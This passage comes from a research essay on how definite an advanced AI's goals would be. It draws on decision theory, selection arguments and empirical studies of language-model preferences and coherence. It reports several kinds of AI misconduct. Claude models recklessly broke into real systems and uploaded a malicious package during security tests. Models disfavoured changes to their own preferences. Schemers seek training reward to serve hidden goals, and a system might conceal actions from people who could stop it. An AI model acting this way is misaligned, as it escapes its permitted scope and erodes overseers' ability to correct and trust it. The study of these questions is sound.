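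One commenter objected that this is a difference in agency, not in goals. A system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking may want the same thing as one that first turns the galaxy into a supercomputer, but consider fewer plans. The definition of goal definiteness used here distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose someone else has already built the supercomputer, and the first system only has to judge whether a world with the resulting proof is better than one without it. If it judges that it is, its goal already covered this case and it had overlooked a means. If it can't rank the two worlds, its goal doesn't cover this case.

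Ngo thinks goals learned on a small scale may also extend to larger scales. Some people now try to influence the whole world, or events centuries ahead, although evolution never selected for caring about such distant things. Similarly, an AI that was always rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere. Developers may encourage this change, because an AI doing a chief executive's work has to weigh consequences years ahead. Ngo is unsure whether large-scale or small-scale goals will develop by default, but finds small-scale goals more natural for a task like managing a particular factory.

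A limited goal doesn't by itself give a system a reason to extend that goal to new situations. A system that wants a cup on a table, for example, has no reason to work out what it would want if putting the cup there required world peace. But a superintelligence could change its surroundings so much that it soon faced situations unlike those in which it learned its concepts. It would then have to extend those concepts to the new situations, stop, or act on something other than its goal.

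### Does a staple count as a paperclip?

Even the standard example of a maximizer may have a vague goal. Petersen asks whether a machine that maximizes paperclips should count staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at first use. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that doesn't settle the matter, because the instruction doesn't specify whether to match the clip's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. The definition matters because if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has reason to spare some paper and people, which makes it much less dangerous.

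Petersen concludes that a superintelligence can't start with a complete version of any complex goal and must work out what the goal means. Petersen calls the obstacle to doing this Hume's dilemma. If some further standard guides how the machine revises its goal, that standard looks like the real final goal. If none does, the revision is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making an overly abstract aim more concrete. The machine looks for a version of the goal that fits its beliefs, its plans and its other aims. A version fails if it both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, or if it requires a material the machine believes doesn't exist. Petersen argues that this standard has enough substance to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

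The standard can rule out some versions of the goal but may leave many. A rule that counts staples as paperclips and a rule that excludes them can both be consistent with everything the machine believes. The machine could choose between them based on something else it cares about, such as what paperclips are for, or it could toss a coin, which would make the goal more definite without teaching the machine anything. Petersen's argument is therefore a good reason to think that many systems would start in the middle range, but a weaker reason to think they would stay there, because each question a system answers about its goal makes the goal more definite.

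### From filling gaps to ethics

Petersen also argues that a machine that worked out its goal in this way might well behave ethically. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant that carries on its aims. Bostrom calls a series of such agents, united by a goal, a teleological thread. Petersen extends the thread backwards to include the machine's designers, so that their aims help determine what the machine's goal means. The designers wanted clips that hold paper, so the machine makes useful ones. The designers are linked to other people in similar ways, with no sharp boundaries between their goals, so the machine would end up reconciling everyone's aims. Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

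One can accept the point about staples and still reject this conclusion. The designers' intentions are part of the machine's history, and it will act on them only if it wants to continue their project. Dung notes that opponents of the orthogonality thesis need to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Blurred boundaries between agents don't establish such a constraint, since a machine could be unsure where its aims end and other people's begin and still give most of other people's aims no weight.

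The philosopher Allan Gibbard challenged the view that consistency alone makes an agent moral by imagining a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. Petersen discusses this case and hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about its copies and descendants will help make it moral where consistency alone would not. But Caligula could hold the same beliefs and want all those copies to suffer.

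The argument may also not apply to a machine with a simple goal. Perhaps builders could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine would have nothing to work out. Petersen estimates about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical.

### What a computer can rank

Some gaps might be unavoidable because no machine has room for a complete ranking. If possible outcomes differ in only 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no machine could store a ranked list of all the outcomes. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought it most unlikely that a real person could store or process a full utility function.

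But a short rule can rank outcomes as well as a list can. The rule "the more yeses the better" ranks all 2^300 outcomes, and Ledger's goal is a rule of this sort. Lopez-Wild proves that an agent can have a computable utility function even when there are infinitely many outcomes. The proof requires the agent's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be computable themselves, which means roughly that a program could gradually identify the gambles the agent likes more than a given simple one and those it likes less. Calculating the utilities can take any finite amount of time and memory, so the theorem doesn't show that the calculation would be quick.

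Limited storage therefore forces gaps only in goals that no short rule can express. Many human goals may be like this. Whether a quiet life is better than a restless one may depend on thousands of details that don't combine in any simple way.

A goal can also be definite but impossible to compute. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes an agent that gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. This goal is definite because it ranks any two of the agent's possible histories. Each history can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1, but if every digit is 0, the search never ends, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1.

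Demski's agent can still make decisions, because it doesn't need to evaluate whole histories. It can estimate the probability that it will ever push the button, and lower this estimate every day that it doesn't. A reviewer in the comments doubts both that agents need uncomputable utility functions and that the method handles them as easily as Demski suggests.

Finding the best action can be hard even when the goal is easy to compute. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, considers an agent that makes many decisions under uncertainty, like a shopper facing hundreds of products. The easy case is a utility function that adds up a separate term for each decision:

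u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

The agent can then make each decision without considering the others. Ledger's count of tonne-kilometres has this form, with one term for each ship, as long as no ship's options depend on what the others do. If Ledger wanted only to carry more than some total, the best choice for each ship would depend on the choices for all the others.

Camara proves that when the decisions are interchangeable, exact maximization is feasible only for utility functions of the additive form. "Feasible" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

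Camara also finds, under a further conjecture, that for many natural goals, an agent with limited time can guarantee itself at least half of the best possible result, but only if its choices don't exactly maximize any utility function. If its choices do maximize one, it can't guarantee any fixed share of the best result. A powerful system with a complete goal might therefore act in ways that no utility function explains, and an observer could mistake it for a system with a vague goal.

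For people too, a hard problem is different from an indefinite goal. Someone packing a suitcase to carry the greatest total value may not know which items to take, although the goal ranks every possible load. In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts reviews two decades of research on this kind of uncertainty, which arises because people lack the time or mental capacity to solve the problem fully. People don't handle this uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes, but they don't simply avoid it either.

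### Whether the gaps shrink as capability grows

More computing power lets a system settle more comparisons between outcomes, but the number of possible comparisons can grow faster. Each yes-or-no fact added to the description of an outcome doubles the number of possible outcomes, so doubling the memory available to list them makes room for only one more fact. A more capable system can also bring about more kinds of outcome. Steward now chooses between cheaper freight and longer shore leave. If it could replace its crews with digital minds that never tire, its idea of treating crews well might not determine whether it should.

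Better science can also leave a goal partly undefined, as in de Blanc's ontological crises, where an agent replaces the model of the world in which its goal was defined. Tegmark writes that, leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal for the whole future would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but that physics may have no well-defined end of time.

For a goal with a short rule, like Ledger's, greater capability mostly improves estimates and plans, unless the concepts in the rule break down. With a goal like Steward's, a more capable system may settle more everyday choices by thinking them through, while the total number of open comparisons grows. That growth would matter little to Steward's conduct if Steward rarely met the new cases, but a great deal if it used its abilities to remake the world.

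### Uncertainty about a goal and the absence of one

A system may hesitate because its goal leaves a comparison open, or because it has a definite goal but doesn't yet know what it is. Suppose another shipping system believes there is a correct weight for customers' interests, equally likely to be 30 or 70 percent. Cheaper freight scores 4.4 at the lower weight and 7.6 at the higher one, an average of 6. Longer leave scores 7.5 and 5.5, an average of 6.5, so this system prefers leave. Steward's goal allows any weight between those two, so Steward can't rank the options.

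The uncertain system also has a clear reason to ask questions. If it learned the correct weight first, it would choose leave if the weight were 30 percent and freight if it were 70 percent, for an average of (7.5 + 7.6) / 2 = 7.55. So it should give up as much as 1.05 points to find out. Steward might ask its owners too, but there may be no correct weight for them to report. Once the uncertain system learns the weight, it will choose like any other system with a complete goal.

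Petersen describes a more general version of this design, which Bostrom favours and which builds on work by Daniel Dewey. The AI estimates how likely each possible utility function is to be the right one, and acts on the weighted average. This average ranks every pair of outcomes even while the AI knows very little about its goal. Doing this exactly would take far too much computation, and nobody knows how to write down the criterion for the right function. If the criterion left several functions equally right, the AI could still average them, but no evidence could correct the weights it used.

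A gap in a goal is different from ignorance of what will happen, though the two are easy to confuse. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* argues that a scientist who searches for alien life isn't ranking preferences coherently, because the search might lead to an invasion, to peaceful contact or only to a Nobel Prize. But the scientist can easily rank these outcomes while being unsure which will follow. Even a scientist with no idea of the probabilities would be ignorant about aliens and could still have a complete goal.

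### Would a system stay in the middle range?

Uncertainty about a definite goal is temporary if the system can learn what the goal is. It may last a long time, because the owners might contradict each other or die before they explain what they want, but each piece of evidence moves the system towards a single ranking.

A system whose goal was to follow other people's wishes could stay in the middle range for longer, because its goal would have the same gaps as their preferences. If Steward's owners couldn't say whether they preferred freight or leave, a system that wanted only what they wanted would have no definite preference either. The owners could also change their instructions every week without changing the system's final goal. Such a system differs from Relay, which carries out instructions without caring whether anyone's wishes come true.

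How long this would last depends on which wishes the system wants to satisfy. If it cares about whatever the owners come to want, it has reason to persuade them to want something simple and easy to achieve, and its goal will become more definite as theirs does. It has no such reason if it cares only about what they would have wanted without its influence, but that may be unclear after it has advised them for ten years.

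Owners may also push a system out of the middle range, for example by replacing "treat crews well" with a number to make its behavior more predictable. A system could also leave the range by accident. Thornley's rule can make Steward trade customers' interests against crews' at a nearly constant rate, although its goal contains no such rate. If a later version of Steward studied records of these trades to learn what it valued, it might mistake the rate for its goal and adopt it. Such a steady record is less likely if the "hot mess" theory is right that more intelligent systems act less coherently.

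These pressures could make a system's goal more definite without ever producing a complete ranking. Steward could settle comparisons as they came up and leave the rest open, and it would never finish because new situations would keep raising questions it hadn't considered. Courts work in a similar way. If the law bans vehicles from a park, a judge decides whether a bicycle is a vehicle when someone rides one there, and centuries of such rulings haven't produced a law that settles every case.

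## What measurements of current AI models show

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which is that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. If this is true of AI, a superintelligence wouldn't steadily pursue a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a survey, and researchers have since measured the errors, stated preferences and idle behaviour of many AI models.

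### The 2023 survey

Fourteen scientists took part, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Neither group knew the hypothesis. In each of the four categories, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

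The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains what the entity does, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the first two criteria favour anything with a simple, specific goal, so a thermostat scores higher than Google. The third depends on whether an entity's parts work against each other. Someone with many complicated aims could do badly on the first two and well on the third.

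Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He suggested that the result could also arise because people understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's and mistake what they don't understand for incoherence. The survey measured what 11 judges believed, so it is only indirect evidence of how intelligent systems behave.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, whose team included Sohl-Dickstein, measured behaviour directly. For a whole test, their measure of error-incoherence is the share of the error that varies from run to run:

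Error-incoherence = total variance / (total bias² + total variance)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs, and questions about risky tendencies such as self-preservation. In most tests, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

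In the coding test, the target is a program that passes every unit test, which is an automatic check of one thing the program should do. Suppose a program faces two unit tests and scores 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. Three imaginary models try the task many times:

| Model | Results | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always passes one test and fails the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
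| B | Passes each test in half of its runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | Passes each test in 90% of its runs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Model B's average score on each test is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.25. The rest of its error is variance. A and B make equally large errors, but A's are perfectly consistent. C is by far the best at programming because it makes few errors, and it has the highest error-incoherence because hardly any of those errors recur every time.

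### Reasoning length and model size

On every task and for every leading model in the study, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The half with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. One commenter on the critical essay found the overall rise unsurprising, since hard questions take longer and also produce more mistakes, but difficulty can't explain the difference between the halves because both answered the same questions.

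The pattern concerns models that happen to think for longer than usual. Allowing more reasoning through the models' own settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini, averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo a step and try it again.

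The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their paths became accurate on average sooner than they became reliable.

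Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, but they didn't test this explanation. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What a share of error says about goals

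The critical essay objects that this ratio reveals little about whether a system pursues goals. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all of its error would be variance, but the error would be tiny, and the model might still competently pursue something its makers don't want. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent. The essay adds that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. It also argues that the small models' bias in the bowl experiment came from a lack of ability, so that bias can't represent the pursuit of a wrong goal.

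Another commenter notes that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player's choices vary a great deal from game to game, even though the player has a definite goal.

A defender of the study replies that we should expect a capable system with the wrong goal to make consistent errors, because it can usually work out which action serves its goal best and would take that action every time. The defender's example is a game-playing agent that learned to move right when its trainers wanted it to collect a coin, and so kept failing in the same way. If capable models mostly fail in varied ways, that is some evidence against hidden goals of this kind. The essay's author answers that a system hiding its goal would look friendly and merely inconsistent while anyone was testing it.

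A commenter writing for the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The commenter suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team's online summary now says the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

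The study is evidence about whether models can carry out long tasks reliably, an ability any system needs, whatever its goal, but the ratio doesn't measure how definite a goal is.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

A study of preferences seems to suggest the opposite. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, answering "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

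They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

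The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of options. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility for them more than 60 percent of the time.

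Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially their strongest ones, had reversed. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

This study and *The Hot Mess of AI* could both be right, because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues average over many short choices and look for a ranking behind them. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated attempts at a task with a known answer. A model could have a stable average ranking of outcomes and still fail in a different way each time it tries to fix a difficult bug.

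The evidence that preferences become more complete is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness partly by how decisively a model chose, and noted that decisive choices might still be arbitrary. Forcing a model to choose also hides any gaps in its preferences.

### Allowing models not to choose

In one of the best-known findings of *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same model on the 11 countries in that comparison. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when it rated them on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

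GPT-4o's answer of "No preference" may express a tie between equally valuable lives rather than a gap in its preferences. Training might also have taught the model to say that lives are equal, whatever it would do if it had to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing some lives more than others when asked directly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. The models could give two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48.2 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 percent of the time, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends".

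"Equal Preference" is naturally read as a tie. "Depends" is harder to interpret because it can result from either an indefinite goal or an incomplete question. If asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, Steward might answer "Depends" because its goal doesn't settle the matter. Ledger might give the same answer because it hasn't been told which choice would move more cargo.

Mahajan and colleagues also checked whether models' stated rankings match those implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They used a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side both in the abstract and in the dilemmas. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the abstract, because this removed its weakest preferences from the stated ranking. When models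 could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they took a side too rarely to produce a reliable ranking. One reading is that models have some firm priorities and leave a great deal undecided, as a system in the middle range would.

The wording of a question can also change which option models choose. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) compares 1,640 responses to each of two logically equivalent versions of a question. Models chose option B in 4.3 percent of responses to one version and 68.8 percent to the other. A preference ranking based on only one wording could therefore reflect the wording rather than a preference.

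### Slightly better options

A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not settle a gap in preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a similar idea to test consistency. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. People and other AI models checked the order, which left 100 sets. They then compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A consistent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

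Averaged across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of comparisons between a set and an outside statement gave results that never moved in the wrong direction. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. Their preference for the better version didn't reliably carry over to comparisons with an outside statement.

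The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole series of seven fail. Most series still rose overall, and a smooth upward curve fitted them well. This suggests that models have a rough ranking with many local reversals, rather than no ranking.

Bigger models weren't always more consistent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, and reasoning made a larger difference than size:

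| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures are evidence against a simple rule that preferences become more coherent with scale. They don't refute *Utility Engineering*'s results for older models, partly because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes size a poor guide to how a model acquired its preferences. The gain from reasoning is closer to what the coherence arguments predict, since a system that thinks before it chooses can notice a conflict between its preferences. But the gain occurs within a single answer, and the experiment doesn't show that models revise their preferences permanently.

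Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68 percent of the comparisons about life and species but only 38 percent of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89 and 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, more reasoning may not help much on subjects where that text contains conflicting views.

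### One noisy ranking or several

Researchers usually treat a model's inconsistent choices as random noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model compared 50 jokes, 50 people in a dilemma about a runaway car, 50 city populations and 50 radioactive half-lives.

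Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. If its choices come from one ranking with independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

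Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it follows each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model switches between three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and uses each equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though every answer follows a consistent ranking. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had nearly five rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. Data from human participants fitted between two and three.

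Steward also has a set of utility functions, but its goal does not rank the options when those functions disagree. A model of the kind Chawla and colleagues describe picks one ranking at random and follows it. Such a model could act decisively every time without having a single ranking that determines all its choices.

Cycles alone don't show that a model has conflicting values. The models also produced cycles when comparing city populations, where each comparison has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's values. Some of the cycles in moral choices may likewise come from how models retrieve and compare information. Chawla and colleagues say that models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

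### Preferences that don't motivate

A model might rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by measuring the preferences of seven models with a method similar to the one in *Utility Engineering*. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit them.

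They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was either one the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of a group it favoured, or one it had ranked low. AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

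Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. Telling a model it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", did so 61.2 percent of the time. Outcomes that almost anyone would call harmful made the work worse, and entries written for them won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no promised outcome.

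This evidence is some of the most relevant to whether these rankings are goals, and it suggests that the measured preferences mostly describe how models answer questions about outcomes. The reaction to harmful outcomes shows that consequences can affect a model's effort, but developers had probably trained the models to avoid such harms. The experiment doesn't rule out that preferences guide other behaviour. A model might write equally well for every sponsor but still donate to one cause over another if it controlled the money.

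### Models without a task

A model's behaviour when it has nothing to do might show whether it has purposes of its own. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model, Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude with no human participant. More than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

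Ko and Geiping mention a simple possible explanation for how Claude's conversations ended, which is that each copy may respond to the other's warmth with slightly more. Small tendencies can then build up over dozens of messages without either copy aiming at the result. As with the ball in the bowl, ending in that state doesn't mean that Claude preferred it or had lost a goal on the way.

Other models also settle into characteristic patterns. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Responses began close together and moved apart until each model had its own region. The same happened when the copies discussed the topic without taking sides. A model's attractor can also depend on its conversation partner. When two different models debated, some pulled their partners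 towards their own style, especially Claude Haiku, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave single agents a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each time an agent finished a response, the system started it again with its notes. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The models, all now old, were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

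None of the 18 agents sat idle. Seven set themselves projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One run of o3 chose to study ant colonies, designed an algorithm that marks bad routes with a repellent scent, and found four bugs in its code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message. It read its notes about itself instead, and treated the failed prediction as an exciting discovery.

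All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and all three runs of Opus produced philosophy, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern. This suggests that some models have strong habits when nobody directs them, but it is weaker evidence that they have final goals. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The system also restarted each agent automatically, so an agent like Relay, which would stop once it had no instructions, could not stay stopped.

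No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. An agent with a strong, lasting goal would usually have had reason to do both. But the agents had little opportunity in ten cycles with no access to the outside world, and a system whose only aim was to write one good essay would have behaved the same way.

A follow-up study from November 2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), found the bliss pattern in models other than Claude Opus 4. The researchers had copies of six models from different companies exchange 60 messages, and several models drifted into the same spiritual state. When the researchers then tested the models on harmful requests, these conversations led to the safest responses of all. The models could still take up a new task after entering the state. Conversation had changed their behaviour, but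 there is no sign that it had removed a final goal.

### Holding on to an assigned task

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave models a role in a single sentence and measured how their stated beliefs changed. Calling a model an AI agent or a philosopher changed few of its answers to a survey about human nature, morality and the purpose of life. Calling it a tax accountant changed more, and adding that the accountant helps clients evade taxes changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined that role in one of the surveys. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others shifted more than half of the answers and made models less likely to call achievement the purpose of life.

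If adding a few words to a prompt can change what a model says the purpose of life is, its answer without them is poor evidence of any final goal. But a model's stated beliefs may be much less stable than its pursuit of a task, so it could take on different personas and still work reliably towards the same task.

The best evidence that current models stick firmly to a task comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted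 evidence that their surroundings were real.

The Claude models caused trouble by sticking to their task after the circumstances that made it acceptable had changed, whereas Hägele and colleagues had imagined an AI that causes an accident because it gets distracted from its job. The people in Ngo's example of the cup drop their goal once circumstances become strange enough, and a person testing a practice network might similarly stop on discovering that it belonged to a real company.

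Four incidents can't show how often this happens, and they were noticed because something had gone wrong. They also don't show whether the models wanted to complete the task or were carrying out instructions without caring about the result, as Relay would. A system that cared about finishing would have some reason to hide its actions from anyone who might stop it, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases. The lack of concealment is consistent with a system like Relay, but also with one that wanted to finish and believed the statement in its instructions that nothing around it was real.

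## What competition among AI systems selects for

Competition can spread a final goal even if no AI system ever changes its own. The theory of natural selection describes processes like this, and it applies to more than living things.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another. Members with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness must be heritable, so that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same. None of these conditions requires DNA, so computer programs can meet them too.

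Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet each condition for natural selection. Systems will vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify existing versions or, when they train from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before. Systems don't have to reproduce for this to happen, because imitation is enough. Google Chrome's features, for example, spread partly because rival browser makers copied them. Systems will also differ in fitness, which Hendrycks defines as how far they propagate, because people will copy the more accurate, efficient and adaptable ones.

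Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose conduct spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. Suppose one AI never breaks the law and another only avoids getting caught breaking it. The second has all the first's options and can also commit profitable crimes, so a company that uses it will tend to do better.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. Hendrycks's examples of selfishness in nature, such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males, come from blind selection, whereas AI developers can look ahead and choose. A domesticated AI could still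 be dangerous, for example if an army bred it to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that compete and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

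### Training as selection

Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. That depends on how selection happens, and at least four processes could drive it: training, the choices of developers and customers, copying by the systems themselves, and open conflict over resources.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among motivations inside a single system. A motivation here is a computation that predicts which actions will lead to some result and makes the system more likely to take them. Training strengthens the computations behind rewarded actions, so a motivation is fit if the actions it favours cause it to have influence over the finished system.

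Their example is an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the highest reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over the finished system, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something that this influence would later help it get, such as paperclips in the distant future, and seeks reward as a means.
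- A patchwork of narrow motivations, such as one for passing tests and one for pleasing the reward model, adds up to the same conduct.

Some of these motivations can be much more definite than others. A schemer might have a complete ranking like Ledger's, while one piece of the patchwork might be only a habit of closing brackets. If they all earn the same reward, other influences determine which ones training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors". For example, one general motivation may take up less of the network than many narrow ones. But narrow habits are faster, because the system needn't work out how each action serves a distant goal.

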